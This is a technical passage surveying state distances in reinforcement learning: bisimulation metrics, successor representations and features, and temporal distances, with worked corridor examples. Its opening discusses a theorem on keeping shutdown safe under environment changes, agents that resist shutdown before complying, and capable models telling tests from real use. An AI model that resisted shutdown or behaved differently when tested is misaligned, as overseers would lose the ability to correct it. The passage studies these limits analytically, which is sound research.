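With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.001 and an escape chance of 0.001 per step, the new state is at most 0.01 away from true shutdown, where the largest possible distance is 1. An agent that keeps trying to leave escapes after 1,000 steps on average. The two states have similar values, as the metric guarantees, but only true shutdown is safe. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring a minimum distance between safe states and all others, but one can check this only after labelling the safe states of the new environment.

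Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees little. Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted change may be extremely small, and that an agent may resist shutdown for a while before complying. They also point out that any MDP would meet their definition of safety if every move had a 1/N chance of causing shutdown.

A distance for agents with a fixed policy, such as a language model, can leave out the reward. Each state combines an embedding, the vector by which the model represents its input, with facts about the world that the model can't see. The distance adds up the changes in transition probabilities and the shifts in the embeddings, and gives the shifts more weight if the policy reacts strongly to them. Since the policy is given, one can use this distance without knowing what objective, if any, the model pursues. The distance compares an MDP with a slightly altered version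 of itself, so the labels of the safe states carry over by construction.

For small enough changes, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by at most a constant times this distance. The constant is (1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) times the number of safe states, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. With λ = 0.9 and one safe state, the constant is 110, so a change of 0.001 could lower the probability of shutdown by up to 0.11. Gunter and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, and its embeddings of the two will be further apart.

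## Whether a distance that preserves values must contain them

Computing a bisimulation metric on a target space requires the target reward, but other distances that guarantee a bound on differences in value may not share this requirement. Any such distance must separate two states whose values differ. It doesn't follow that anyone can work out the values from the distance, or that building it requires knowing them.

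### Why states with different values must be kept apart

Suppose V is Lipschitz under d with constant K, so that |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ K d(s, t). Then d(s, t) must be at least |V(s) − V(t)|/K, so it is positive wherever the values differ. This holds however d is built, for example from a reward, a map of the building or a neural network.

For K = 1, the smallest distance that works is the value gap, |V(s) − V(t)|. It is a pseudometric because the gap between s and u can't exceed the gap between s and t plus the gap between t and u.

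According to Castro and colleagues, a learner may over-generalise if the distance is smaller than the value gap, giving similar values to states that ought to have different ones. If the distance is much larger than the gap, the learner may under-generalise and miss similarities it could have used.

Someone who picks a distance without knowing the reward risks the first error. Because the corridor is mirror-symmetric, they might put its two ends at distance zero. That is correct if the reward is in the middle cell, but if it is in cell 3, the ends differ in value by 1.9 and the guarantee fails for every K.

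### A distance that guarantees every value and reveals none

The identity metric puts any two different states at distance 1. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* notes that every bounded function is Lipschitz under it. The constant is the difference between the function's largest and smallest values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all values lie between 0 and 10, so the Lipschitz constant K = 10 works for the optimal values of every such reward. We can define this distance without knowing the reward, and it gives no information about the values.

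The guarantee is also useless for extrapolation. If we have solved cell 3 and found V∗(3) = 10, the identity metric implies only that every other value is between 0 and 10, which we already knew. A nearest-neighbour estimate also fails, because all solved states are equally far from any unsolved state.

When the reward is unknown, step counting bounds value gaps no more tightly than the identity metric. Its constant for the corridor, computed from the largest possible reward gap, was also 10, so it allows a value gap of 10 between neighbouring cells and 20 between the two ends. The identity metric allows 10 in both cases.

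At the opposite extreme, the trivial metric puts all states at distance zero. We can then copy any state's value to any other state, but only constant functions are Lipschitz under this metric.

Ferns and colleagues had to rule out a similar case when they chose their requirements for a metric. A distance of 0 between bisimilar states and 1 between all others is easy to compute and gives some information about optimal values, but it distinguishes no more than exact bisimulation does. They therefore also required distances to vary smoothly with differences in rewards and probabilities.

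### What one can recover from a distance

If the distance is exactly the value gap, it determines V up to sign and an added constant. Suppose we know the three value gaps in the original corridor and that V∗(3) = 10. Cell 2 is at distance 1 from cell 3, so it is worth 9 or 11. Cell 1 is at distance 1.9 from cell 3 and 0.9 from cell 2, so cell 2's value lies between the other two. The values of cells 1, 2 and 3 are therefore either 8.1, 9 and 10 or 11.9, 11 and 10.

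The added constant doesn't change which action is best, but the sign does. In the second solution, the agent should go left, and the Bellman equation would then require rewards of 1.19, 0.29 and 0.10 in the three cells. Knowing that no reward exceeds 1 is enough to reject that solution here.

The bisimulation metric alone doesn't determine the optimal values, even up to sign and a constant. Suppose the reward in cell 3 is −1 instead of 1. The reward gaps don't change, so neither do the bisimulation distances. But the agent now avoids cell 3, and the optimal values are 0, 0 and −1. The value gap between cells 1 and 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.

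Together with the transition probabilities, however, it does determine the reward up to sign and a constant, provided the reward depends only on the state. Rearranging the metric's defining equation gives

|r(s) − r(t)| = d(s, t) − c · maxₐ W_d( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ).

For cells 3 and 2 this is 5.26 − 0.9 × 4.74 = 1, and for cells 2 and 1 it is 4.74 − 0.9 × 5.26 = 0. So anyone who supplies a bisimulation metric for a target space with known dynamics has already supplied nearly all of its reward.

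### The bisimulation metric as a value function

The link between the metric and values is even closer, because the metric is itself the optimal value function of another decision problem. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions* (Ferns and Precup, 2014) builds that problem from two copies of the original MDP.

A state of the paired problem is a pair (s, t), one state for each copy. The agent chooses a single action a, which both copies carry out. The reward is the gap |r(s, a) − r(t, a)|, and the discount factor is c. (Ferns and Precup also multiply the reward gap by 1 − c, as on the 2004 scale.) The next pair is drawn from a coupling of the two next-state distributions, so each copy on its own moves as it did in the original MDP.

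Each choice of couplings gives a different paired problem. The bisimulation metric d is the optimal value function of the paired problem whose couplings make the values as small as possible. For each pair of states and each action, some coupling attains the minimum in the Wasserstein distance. If we use these couplings as the transition probabilities, the equation d = F(d) becomes the Bellman optimality equation of the paired problem. That equation has only one solution, so d is the optimal value function. Any other choice of couplings gives average distances at least as large, so its optimal values can't be smaller. Most of the proof's difficulty comes from continuous state spaces, where the couplings must also vary measurably with the pair.

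Ferns and Precup point out a simple way to read values off the metric. Add an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which never gives a reward. Since the second copy stays there for certain, only one coupling is possible, and the distance from s to the added state z satisfies

d(s, z) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a)| + c Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s′, z) ], with the sum running over all next states s′.

If c = γ and rewards are nonnegative, this is the Bellman equation for V∗. In the corridor, cells 1, 2 and 3 are at distances of 8.1, 9 and 10 from the added state z, and their distances from one another are unchanged. The added state provides a zero point, which the distances between cells lack. If the reward in cell 3 is −1, the distances to z are still 8.1, 9 and 10, but they no longer equal the values, because they depend on the size of the reward and not its sign.

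Computing the metric is therefore at least as hard as computing optimal values. Ferns and Precup conjectured that the two problems belong to the same polynomial-time complexity class. Pérez's policy iteration supports the conjecture for a fixed discount factor.

The construction also gives a family of bounds that are easier to compute. Under any coupling, the optimal values of the paired problem are at least as large as the metric, so they keep the value guarantee. Moving the two copies independently is the easiest choice, but it can put a state at a positive distance from itself, as in MICo. Ferns and Precup suggest replacing each distance with the length of the shortest path between the two states, which may pass through other states. The result is a pseudometric that is still at least as large as the bisimulation metric. In the earlier example, this reduces the starting cell's distance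 from itself from 0.45 to zero and leaves the other distances unchanged.

They left open whether the same construction would measure how similar the states of two different MDPs are. Tao and colleagues later defined a distance between MDPs that solves the corresponding equation. The equation includes a reward gap, and computing that gap requires the rewards of both MDPs.

### Covering more than one reward

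A designer who doesn't know the target reward may still have a list of candidates. Under a suitable distance, the optimal values for every reward on the list would be Lipschitz with constant 1. Such a distance must be at least as large as each reward's value gap, so the smallest one is the largest gap over the list:

d(s, t) = max over rewards r in the list of |V∗_r(s) − V∗_r(t)|.

Adding a reward to the list can increase this distance but never decrease it, so it can separate states that were at distance zero but cannot merge states that were apart.

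An agent moves among four cells arranged in a square. It can go north, south, east or west, and stays put when it hits a wall. The northern reward is 1 in the two northern cells and 0 elsewhere, and the eastern reward is 1 in the two eastern cells and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, under either reward, a cell has value 10 if its reward is 1 and value 9 if its reward is 0. The table gives the gaps in value between cells under each reward, the larger of the two gaps, and the gaps under the average of the two rewards.

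| Cells | Northern reward | Eastern reward | Larger gap | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NW and NE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| SW and SE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| NW and SW | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| NE and SE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| NW and SE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| NE and SW | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |

For either reward alone, we can merge the four cells into two. To cover both rewards, the distance must be 1 between any two different cells. This is the identity metric, which allows no merging.

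A distance that covers two rewards may fail to cover their average. In the last column, the average reward produces a gap of 1.45 between NE and SW, although neither of its components produces a gap above 1. This is because the agent at SW is one step from a northern cell and one step from an eastern cell, but two steps from the only cell that is both northern and eastern.

A distance that preserves optimal values under rewards A and B may not preserve them under the average of A and B, even for states at distance zero. Suppose that in state s one action earns 1 under A only and the other earns 1 under B only, while in state t a single action earns 1 under both, and all later rewards are zero. Both states have optimal value 1 under A and under B, but under the average reward s has optimal value 0.5 and t has optimal value 1. This problem doesn't arise for a fixed policy, since V_π under the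 average reward is the average of V_π under A and V_π under B.

If the list includes every reward between 0 and 1, no two states can be merged in any MDP. Let the reward be 1 in state s and 0 elsewhere. From any other state, the agent earns nothing until it reaches s, which takes at least one step, so that state's value is at most γV∗(s). Since V∗(s) is at least 1, the two values differ by at least 1 − γ. This bound holds even for perfect duplicates, such as cells 1 and 1′ of the five-cell corridor.

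Merging any states therefore requires ruling out some rewards, which takes knowledge of what the designer wants. In the square, knowing that the reward ignores the difference between east and west justifies merging NW with NE before anyone has decided what the reward is. This is much less than knowing the reward, but it can't be derived from the dynamics. For some sets of rewards, successor representations give the largest gap in closed form.

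One can also drop the requirement that the distance work for every reward on the list. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers an agent that faces a series of tasks drawn from a known distribution. The abstraction merges nearly all pairs of states that, with high probability over the tasks, meet a chosen criterion such as having similar optimal values. If the northern reward came up in 95% of tasks and the eastern one in the rest, one might merge NW with NE and accept a loss in one task out of 20. That is reasonable for an agent that will face many tasks, but less so for a single transfer, where the rare reward may be the one the designer meant.

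### Covering more policies

Keeping a single reward and asking for guarantees about more policies has a similar cost. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* defines a distance as the largest difference in action values over all policies π and all actions a:

d(s, t) = max over π and a of |Q_π(s, a) − Q_π(t, a)|.

Every policy's action values are Lipschitz with constant 1 under this distance. Some exploration algorithms require this property, and the bisimulation metric doesn't provide it. For the original corridor, the distances compare as follows.

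| Cells | Gap in V∗ | Largest gap in Q∗ | Bisimulation metric | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 5.26 | 9.10 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.74 | 9.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 5.74 | 10.00 |

When the distance covers all policies, every two cells are nearly as far apart as they could be, so it allows little more generalisation than the identity metric. It even separates bisimilar states. In the five-cell corridor, a policy can go right in cell 2 but go left in its duplicate, cell 2′, and keep going left from there. Going right is then worth 8.1 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 1′, so those two cells are 8.1 apart.

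The exact distance may also be NP-hard to compute, even though the maximum is over a finite set of extreme policies. The paper's experiments on Garnet MDPs therefore used only 50 sampled policies. A distance computed from a sample has to account for fewer policies than the exact one, which may partly explain why it did better than the bisimulation metric in those experiments.

The bisimulation metric lies between the extremes in the table, and it is also a largest gap over a set of functions. Luckhardt, Beohar and Kupke (2025), in *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces*, describe the set for rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with the constant function 1. From functions f and g already in the set, one may form 1 − f, the smaller of f and g, and f plus or minus a constant, cut off at 0 and 1. For each action a, one may also form the function

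(1 − c) r(s, a) + c Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

Repeating this last step gives the discounted reward for a fixed sequence of actions. In the corridor, repeating "left, right" earns 5.26 from cell 3 and nothing from cell 2 before rescaling, and the difference is exactly the distance between the two cells. One can also form the larger of two functions f and g, as 1 minus the smaller of 1 − f and 1 − g. The set therefore includes the result of every round of value iteration with γ = c, and the guarantee for V∗ follows.

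The rules don't allow adding two functions, because if each function's values at s and t differ by the full distance between s and t, the values of their sum can differ by twice as much. For this reason, Luckhardt and colleagues could not split the reward from the expected future value.

### The same trade for models

Someone building a model of an environment must also choose what to preserve. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if one Bellman update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. As the sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment, until only the true model is left.

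Suppose we know the corridor's rewards and want a model that is correct for the function V∗, with values 8.1, 9 and 10, under every policy. In the true corridor, going right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, which is worth 9. A false model might instead send the agent to cell 3 with probability 0.474 and otherwise leave it in cell 1. The expected value of the next cell is still 0.474 × 10 + 0.526 × 8.1 = 9, so the model qualifies even though the true corridor doesn't allow a jump over cell 2.

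If we also use the optimal values for a reward in the middle cell (4.74, 5.26 and 4.74), the true model gives 5.26 for going right from cell 1, and the false one gives 4.74. The two functions and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 give three equations for three unknown probabilities, so only the true model is left.

For m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues bound the dimension of the set of remaining transition models by |S|(|S||A| − mk). In the corridor, with policies that cover both actions, the bound reaches zero only when there are three functions. It is looser than the direct calculation because it does not use the fact that the probabilities sum to 1.

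*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement, that each policy's final value be the same in the model as in the environment. Several models can meet it even when the requirement covers all policies, and planning with any of them then gives an optimal policy. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, has no effect on the values under the current reward, the model may predict that part entirely wrongly. If a later reward depends on the background, however, planning with such a model is no longer reliable.

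A distance can also preserve the optimal policy without preserving values. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) merges states and actions while allowing errors in value that don't affect the optimal policy. In its tests, the method merged mostly states in a four-room navigation task and mostly actions in a taxi task. In the original corridor, going right is optimal in all three cells, so a distance of zero between them is enough to copy the policy, although values copied the same way could be wrong by 1.9.

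## Comparing states by where they lead: successor representations

A distance that covers a set of rewards must be at least as large as the largest gap in value that any of them produces. For a fixed policy, we can find that gap without solving the MDP separately for each reward. The number of times an agent will visit each state doesn't depend on the reward, so we can compute the visits once and then use them to calculate values under any reward.

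Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that how far a learner should generalise from one state to another depends on how similar their successors are. The successor representation makes this precise. Its entry M(s, u) is the expected discounted number of visits to state u by an agent that starts in s and follows π, counting the start as a visit. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under π and I is the identity matrix, then

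M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹.

For the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and an agent that always goes right, the entries are as follows.

| Start | Visits to cell 1 | Visits to cell 2 | Visits to cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The value of a state is its row of M multiplied by the rewards:

V_π(s) = Σ M(s, u) r(u), with the sum running over all states u.

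If the reward depends on the action, r(u) is its average under π. When the only reward is 1 in cell 3, the values are the last column of M, which contains the same 8.1, 9 and 10 as before. Each column is the value function for a reward of 1 in one cell, so an agent can learn M from experience with the methods it would use to learn values.

Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the rows by 1 − γ and read them as probabilities. If an agent starts in cell 1 and its path ends at each step with probability 0.1, the path ends in cells 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. In continuous spaces, an agent may never visit the same state twice, so the successor measure, described in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025),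 counts visits to sets of states instead.

### Bounds for three sets of rewards

The gap in value between states s and t is

V_π(s) − V_π(t) = Σ [M(s, u) − M(t, u)] r(u).

If all we know is that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is largest when the reward is 1 wherever the difference between the rows is positive and 0 elsewhere. Because the two rows have the same sum, the positive differences add up to half the sum of the absolute differences:

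|V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ ½ Σ |M(s, u) − M(t, u)|.

In the corridor, the bound is 1 for cells 3 and 2, 1 for cells 2 and 1, and 1.9 for cells 3 and 1. No smaller bound holds for this set of rewards, because for each pair some reward makes the values differ by exactly the bound. For cells 2 and 1, that reward is 1 in cells 2 and 3 and 0 in cell 1, which gives values of 10 and 9.

This bound can be much tighter than the on-policy bisimulation metric, which adds up absolute reward gaps, so gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel. Suppose an agent alternates between two cells, one of which gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9 the values of the cells are 5.26 and 4.74. The on-policy metric puts the cells at distance 10, because their rewards differ at every step. Half the summed absolute difference between their rows of the successor representation is 0.53, exactly the gap in value. The bound also takes less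 computation, because there are no transport problems to solve. Inverting a matrix and comparing all pairs of rows each take on the order of |S|³ operations.

If we also know that similar states have similar rewards, we can get a smaller bound. Suppose a distance ρ between states is given, and the rewards of any two states u and v differ by at most L · ρ(u, v). After multiplication by 1 − γ, the rows are probability distributions, and the averages of such a reward under two distributions differ by at most L times their Wasserstein distance. Therefore

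|V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ (L/(1 − γ)) · W_ρ( (1 − γ)M(s, ·), (1 − γ)M(t, ·) ).

The earlier result for a given distance ρ also required γL_P < 1, so that one step could not stretch distances too much. This bound doesn't need that condition, because the rows already describe where the agent ends up. In the process that doubles x until it reaches 1, the bound equals the true gap of 3.92 between states 0 and 1/1024. But L, like L_R, is an assumption about the reward.

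A designer may instead know which features of a state matter. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = φ(s) · w, where φ(s) is a vector of features and w a vector of weights. (They define features for whole transitions, which works in the same way.) The successor features of a state are the expected discounted sum of the features the agent will meet from there on:

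ψ(s) = Σ M(s, u) φ(u), so V_π(s) = ψ(s) · w.

The gap in value is then at most ‖w‖ · ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the only feature in the corridor is whether a cell is next to an end wall, cells 1, 2 and 3 have feature values 1, 0 and 1, and their successor features are 9.1, 9 and 10.

The table compares the three bounds for the corridor. The Lipschitz column uses step counting with L = 0.5, so the reward can change by at most 1 from end to end. The last bound assumes the weight on the wall feature is between −1 and 1.

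| Cells | Gap for a reward in cell 3 | Any reward from 0 to 1 | Lipschitz reward | Reward for walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.45 | 0.90 |

Some entries in the last two columns are smaller than the true gaps for a reward in cell 3. That reward jumps by 1 in a single step and distinguishes the two end walls, so neither of the narrower sets contains it. If a designer assumes a set that doesn't contain the actual reward, the resulting number may look like a guaranteed bound, but the true gap can exceed it.

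None of these distances uses the reward directly, so we can compute them before choosing it. If cell 3 has an undecided reward r, the bisimulation distance between cells 1 and 2 is 4.74|r|, which we can't evaluate until we choose r, but the successor distance between them is 1 for any r. The successor distance can still depend on the reward indirectly if π is the optimal policy for that reward. Without a reward, the designer has to choose π in some other way, such as by letting the agent act at random.

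### Why no two states merge

The matrix M has an inverse, I − γP. A matrix with two identical rows has no inverse, so no two states have the same row. Half the total absolute difference between any two rows is at least 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53 at γ = 0.9. The two alternating cells are this far apart. Lehnert and Littman's derivation shows that the inverse also lets us recover every transition probability under π from M.

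In the five-cell corridor, cell 1 and its duplicate 1′ are bisimilar, but their rows count visits to different cells. The distance between the rows is 1.9, the same as for cells 1 and 3. If the designer uses features that are equal for duplicates, cells 1 and 1′ have the same successor features and the distance between them is 0. By choosing such features, the designer decides that the reward will not distinguish between the duplicates.

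### One policy at a time

All of these bounds are for V_π and can fail for V∗. Suppose going right from either cell A or cell B leads to a dead end X. Going left from B leads to another dead end Y, while going left from A runs into a wall. If the agent always goes right, the rows for A and B differ only in the starting cell, so the distance is 1. But if Y is the only cell with a reward, V∗(B) is 9 and V∗(A) is 0.

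*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that getting the optimal values for a reward requires the successor measure of the policy that is optimal for that reward. A valid bound on V∗ is therefore the largest distance under any policy that is optimal for some reward in the set.

This bound can be very loose. In the corridor, if both end cells have a reward of 1, it is optimal to go left in cells 1 and 2 and right in cell 3. Under this policy, agents starting in cells 2 and 3 never visit the same state, so the distance between these cells is 10. Yet for any reward between 0 and 1, their optimal values differ by at most 1, because an agent in either cell can reach the other in one step. The bound is loose because it applies this policy to rewards for which the policy is bad.

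Barreto and colleagues store the successor features of policies learned for earlier rewards. When a new reward arrives, they multiply the stored features by the new reward's weights to compute each old policy's value under that reward. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. They call this generalized policy improvement and prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every old one, apart from estimation errors.

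The combined policy can be much better than either policy alone. Suppose the agent knows "always left" and "always right", and the new reward is in the middle cell, cell 2. Neither policy is worth more than 1 from any cell, because each passes through the middle at most once. The combined policy goes right from cell 1 and left from cell 3. From cell 2 it can go either way, since leaving under one policy and returning under the other is worth 1 + 0.81. The agent therefore keeps leaving the middle and returning, which is optimal and worth 5.26 from there.

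A second theorem bounds the loss compared with the optimal policy. If the estimates are exact, the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · φ_max · min over old rewards j of ‖w − w_j‖,

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. This distance is between rewards, not states, and it requires the new weights w. In the corridor, with one feature per cell, it is 20 × √2 = 28.3, although the actual loss is 0 and no policy could lose more than 10.

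### Experiments on changing rewards

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 250 navigation tasks in a building of four rooms, where the rewards for three classes of object changed from task to task. Their method collected more than twice as much reward as a competing method that also reused old policies. In a second test, an agent learned to move a robot arm to four targets and then did well on eight others. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already described the unseen rewards to the agent.

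In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) moved the goal of a 10 × 10 grid between its corners every 100 episodes. Episodes took 34.5 steps on average with reused successor features and 99.5 with ordinary value learning. This advantage depended on the agent exploring almost at random again after every change. When it chose a random action 30% of the time throughout, it learned the first goal but reached the 200-step limit on the next ones. They attribute the failure to the fact that successor features depend on a policy. If the optimal action changes in one state, the successor features of the states leading to it change too, so the agent has to relearn them.

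Lehnert and Littman therefore transferred the grouping of states instead of the successor features. Their representation is reward-predictive, meaning it keeps enough information to predict the expected rewards after any sequence of actions. Suppose a representation assigns each state to one of finitely many classes, and the class alone determines the immediate rewards and the successor features under some policy defined on the classes. They prove that such a representation merges only bisimilar states. Without the reward condition, a single class containing every state would satisfy the remaining condition, since each state would have 10 future visits to that class.

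They tested this on a combination lock with three dials of five digits each. In training, the right-hand dial spun at random and did not affect the reward, so the 125 states reduced to 25. On a new lock with a different winning combination and the left dial turning the other way, the learned grouping helped almost as much as one written by hand. On another lock, the middle dial spun at random and the right-hand dial affected the reward. The old grouping left out the right-hand dial, so learning was slower with it than with no grouping.

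Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared the two kinds of transfer. The agent went through five mazes built from two mirror-image maps, with an irrelevant variable, such as whether it was light or dark, added to the state. Reusing successor features slowed learning compared with starting afresh, while reusing the groupings of states sped it up on the later mazes. But the agent had to gather experience in each new maze, including its rewards, to choose a grouping.

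More recent work often keeps the original setting. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses five test domains, and the tasks within each domain have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards.

### Putting some of the reward back

*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies the default representation, which includes the rewards an agent collects along the way. Like the successor representation, it sums over all paths from s to u, weighted by their probability. The successor representation also multiplies each path's probability by γ for every step, while the default representation multiplies it by exp(R/λ), where R is the total reward along the path. The constant λ sets the penalty for deviating from a default policy, such as moving at random. Tse and colleagues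 prove that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors when all states have the same negative reward.

They compared the two on grids where each step gave a reward of −1, some tiles gave −20, and the shortest route crossed those tiles. They turned the top eigenvector of each matrix into an extra reward that guided the agent towards the goal. The agent went straight across the −20 tiles when this extra reward came from the successor representation, and around them when it came from the default representation.

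The default representation also gives optimal values rather than the values of a fixed policy, but for a modified problem in which deviating from the default policy is penalized. In a test with four goals, it directly produced the optimal policy for this modified problem whenever the rewards at the goals changed, while successor features guaranteed only a policy as good as the stored ones. But the default representation has to be learned again if the reward changes anywhere other than at a terminal state, where an episode ends. To use it in a target space, a designer would need the reward of every nonterminal state.

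### Comparing two state spaces

Each column of M corresponds to a state of one particular MDP. Cell 3 of the old corridor has the row (0, 0, 10), and cell 3 of the four-cell corridor has the row (0, 0, 1, 9). We can't subtract one from the other until we decide which columns correspond. If we match cells by counting from the right-hand wall, old cell 3 and new cell 4 are at distance 0. If we count from the left, old cell 3 is closest to new cell 3, at distance 9.

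Sorting the entries of each row would remove the need for a correspondence, but it would also remove the information we want. If the agent always moves clockwise in the four-cell ring, every cell has the same sorted row, so we can't use the sorted rows to identify A, where the designer wants the reward.

With shared features, we don't have to match individual states. The features "has a wall on its right" and "is the third cell from the left" describe the old reward equally well, but they differ in the new corridor. In the old corridor, both are 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, so the successor features of its three cells are 8.1, 9 and 10 whichever feature we use.

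| Feature | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on its right | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Third from the left | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

New cell 4 matches old cell 3 exactly under the first feature, while new cell 3 is the closest match under the second. We can't use data from the old corridor to choose between the features, because they never differ there. Choosing a feature also extends the reward, because once φ is defined on the new cells and w is known, r = φ · w gives each of them a reward without any distance. Successor features then only help to find the values.

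*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes successor features as built on top of an agent-space, whose features have the same meaning in every task. It notes that people usually have to engineer agent-spaces by hand.

Some newer results allow the dynamics to change but keep the states fixed. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) gives separate weights to the reward and the transitions. It bounds the difference between the optimal action values of two MDPs by (δ + γκQ)/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest difference in reward, κ measures the difference in transitions, and Q is the smaller of the two MDPs' largest action values. The bound compares the same state and action in both MDPs, so it assumes the correspondence that a transfer method would have to find for a new state space.

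Different humanoid robots have different state spaces. *CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that approximates one robot's successor measure and can turn any reward into a vector that controls how the robot acts. Training the same kind of model on a second robot produces vectors whose meanings are unrelated to those of the first model's vectors. To connect the robots, *CrossBFM* uses software to fit recorded human motions to every robot, frame by frame. It then trains a network to give each frame on a new robot the vector that the first robot's model gives to the same frame.

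The method carried over all 41 rewards that Do and colleagues tried, and it took about 10 hours of computing on one graphics card instead of more than 100. On a robot left out of the network's training but with a similar body, the vectors achieved up to 89% of the motion-tracking performance of the robots included. However, the correspondence comes from the fitted human motions, not from the successor measure. They also had to restate the rewards in terms that apply to every robot, such as the height of the knees and how upright the body is. A reward for the angle of a joint that the new robot lacks has no counterpart in these terms.

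## Comparing states by travel time: temporal distances

Successor representations gave only a loose bound on optimal values for cells 2 and 3 of the corridor. A much tighter bound followed because an agent in either cell can reach the other in one step. Temporal distances extend this argument to any pair of states.

### Measuring a trip by its discount

Let T be the number of steps an agent needs to reach state t for the first time, starting from s. T is 0 if s and t are the same state, and infinite if the agent never arrives. The temporal distance from s to t is

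d(s, t) = −log max over policies π of E[γ^T], where γ^T counts as 0 if the agent never arrives.

When every move is deterministic, this distance is the smallest number of steps from one state to the other, times log(1/γ). At γ = 0.9 each step adds 0.105, so cells 1 and 3 of the corridor are 0.21 apart.

The definition also works when the agent may never arrive. Suppose every action in state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and the agent can never leave either. The expected number of steps from A to B is infinite, because the agent never reaches B half the time. The expected discount is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.80, about the same as for a state that the agent always reaches in seven or eight steps.

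Temporal distances obey the triangle inequality. An agent in s can travel to a waypoint w by the best policy for reaching w, then switch to the best policy for reaching t. The two trips are independent once the agent is in w, so the expected discount of the whole trip is the product of the two expected discounts. The agent may pass through t earlier, which only helps, so the best policy for going from s to t does at least as well as this product. Taking −log turns the product into a sum:

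d(s, t) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, t).

Temporal distances need not be symmetric. In the five-cell corridor, an agent can go from cell 1′ to cell 1 in two steps, but no cell leads back to 1′, so the distance is 0.21 from 1′ to 1 and infinite from 1 to 1′. A distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric is called a quasimetric.

*Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives the same quantity from the successor representation and calls it the successor distance. Every visit to t happens at or after the first arrival there, so M(s, t) = E[γ^T] · M(t, t) for any fixed policy. Dividing M(s, t) by M(t, t) gives E[γ^T], the expected discount for the trip. For the agent that always goes right, M(1, 3) is 8.1 and M(3, 3) is 10, so the ratio is 0.81, the discount for two steps. Without the division, a state would generally not be at distance zero from itself.

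In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) give each transition a cost and define the distance from s to t as the smallest expected total cost of reaching t, without discounting. They prove that these distances always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric on a set of states arises from some MDP. If transitions are deterministic and each has cost 1, their distance is the step count, which differs from the temporal distance only by the factor log(1/γ). From A to B, however, their distance is infinite.

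### A bound on optimal values that needs no reward

Suppose that no reward is negative. An agent in s can travel to t, keep whatever it earns on the way, and act optimally from there. This plan is worth at least E[γ^T] V∗(t), and the optimal plan is worth at least as much:

V∗(s) ≥ e^(−d(s, t)) · V∗(t).

If rewards also never exceed 1, then V∗(t) is at most 1/(1 − γ), so

V∗(t) − V∗(s) ≤ (1 − e^(−d(s, t))) / (1 − γ).

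Swapping s and t bounds the difference in the other direction. If the agent can get from each state to the other in at most k steps, their optimal values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

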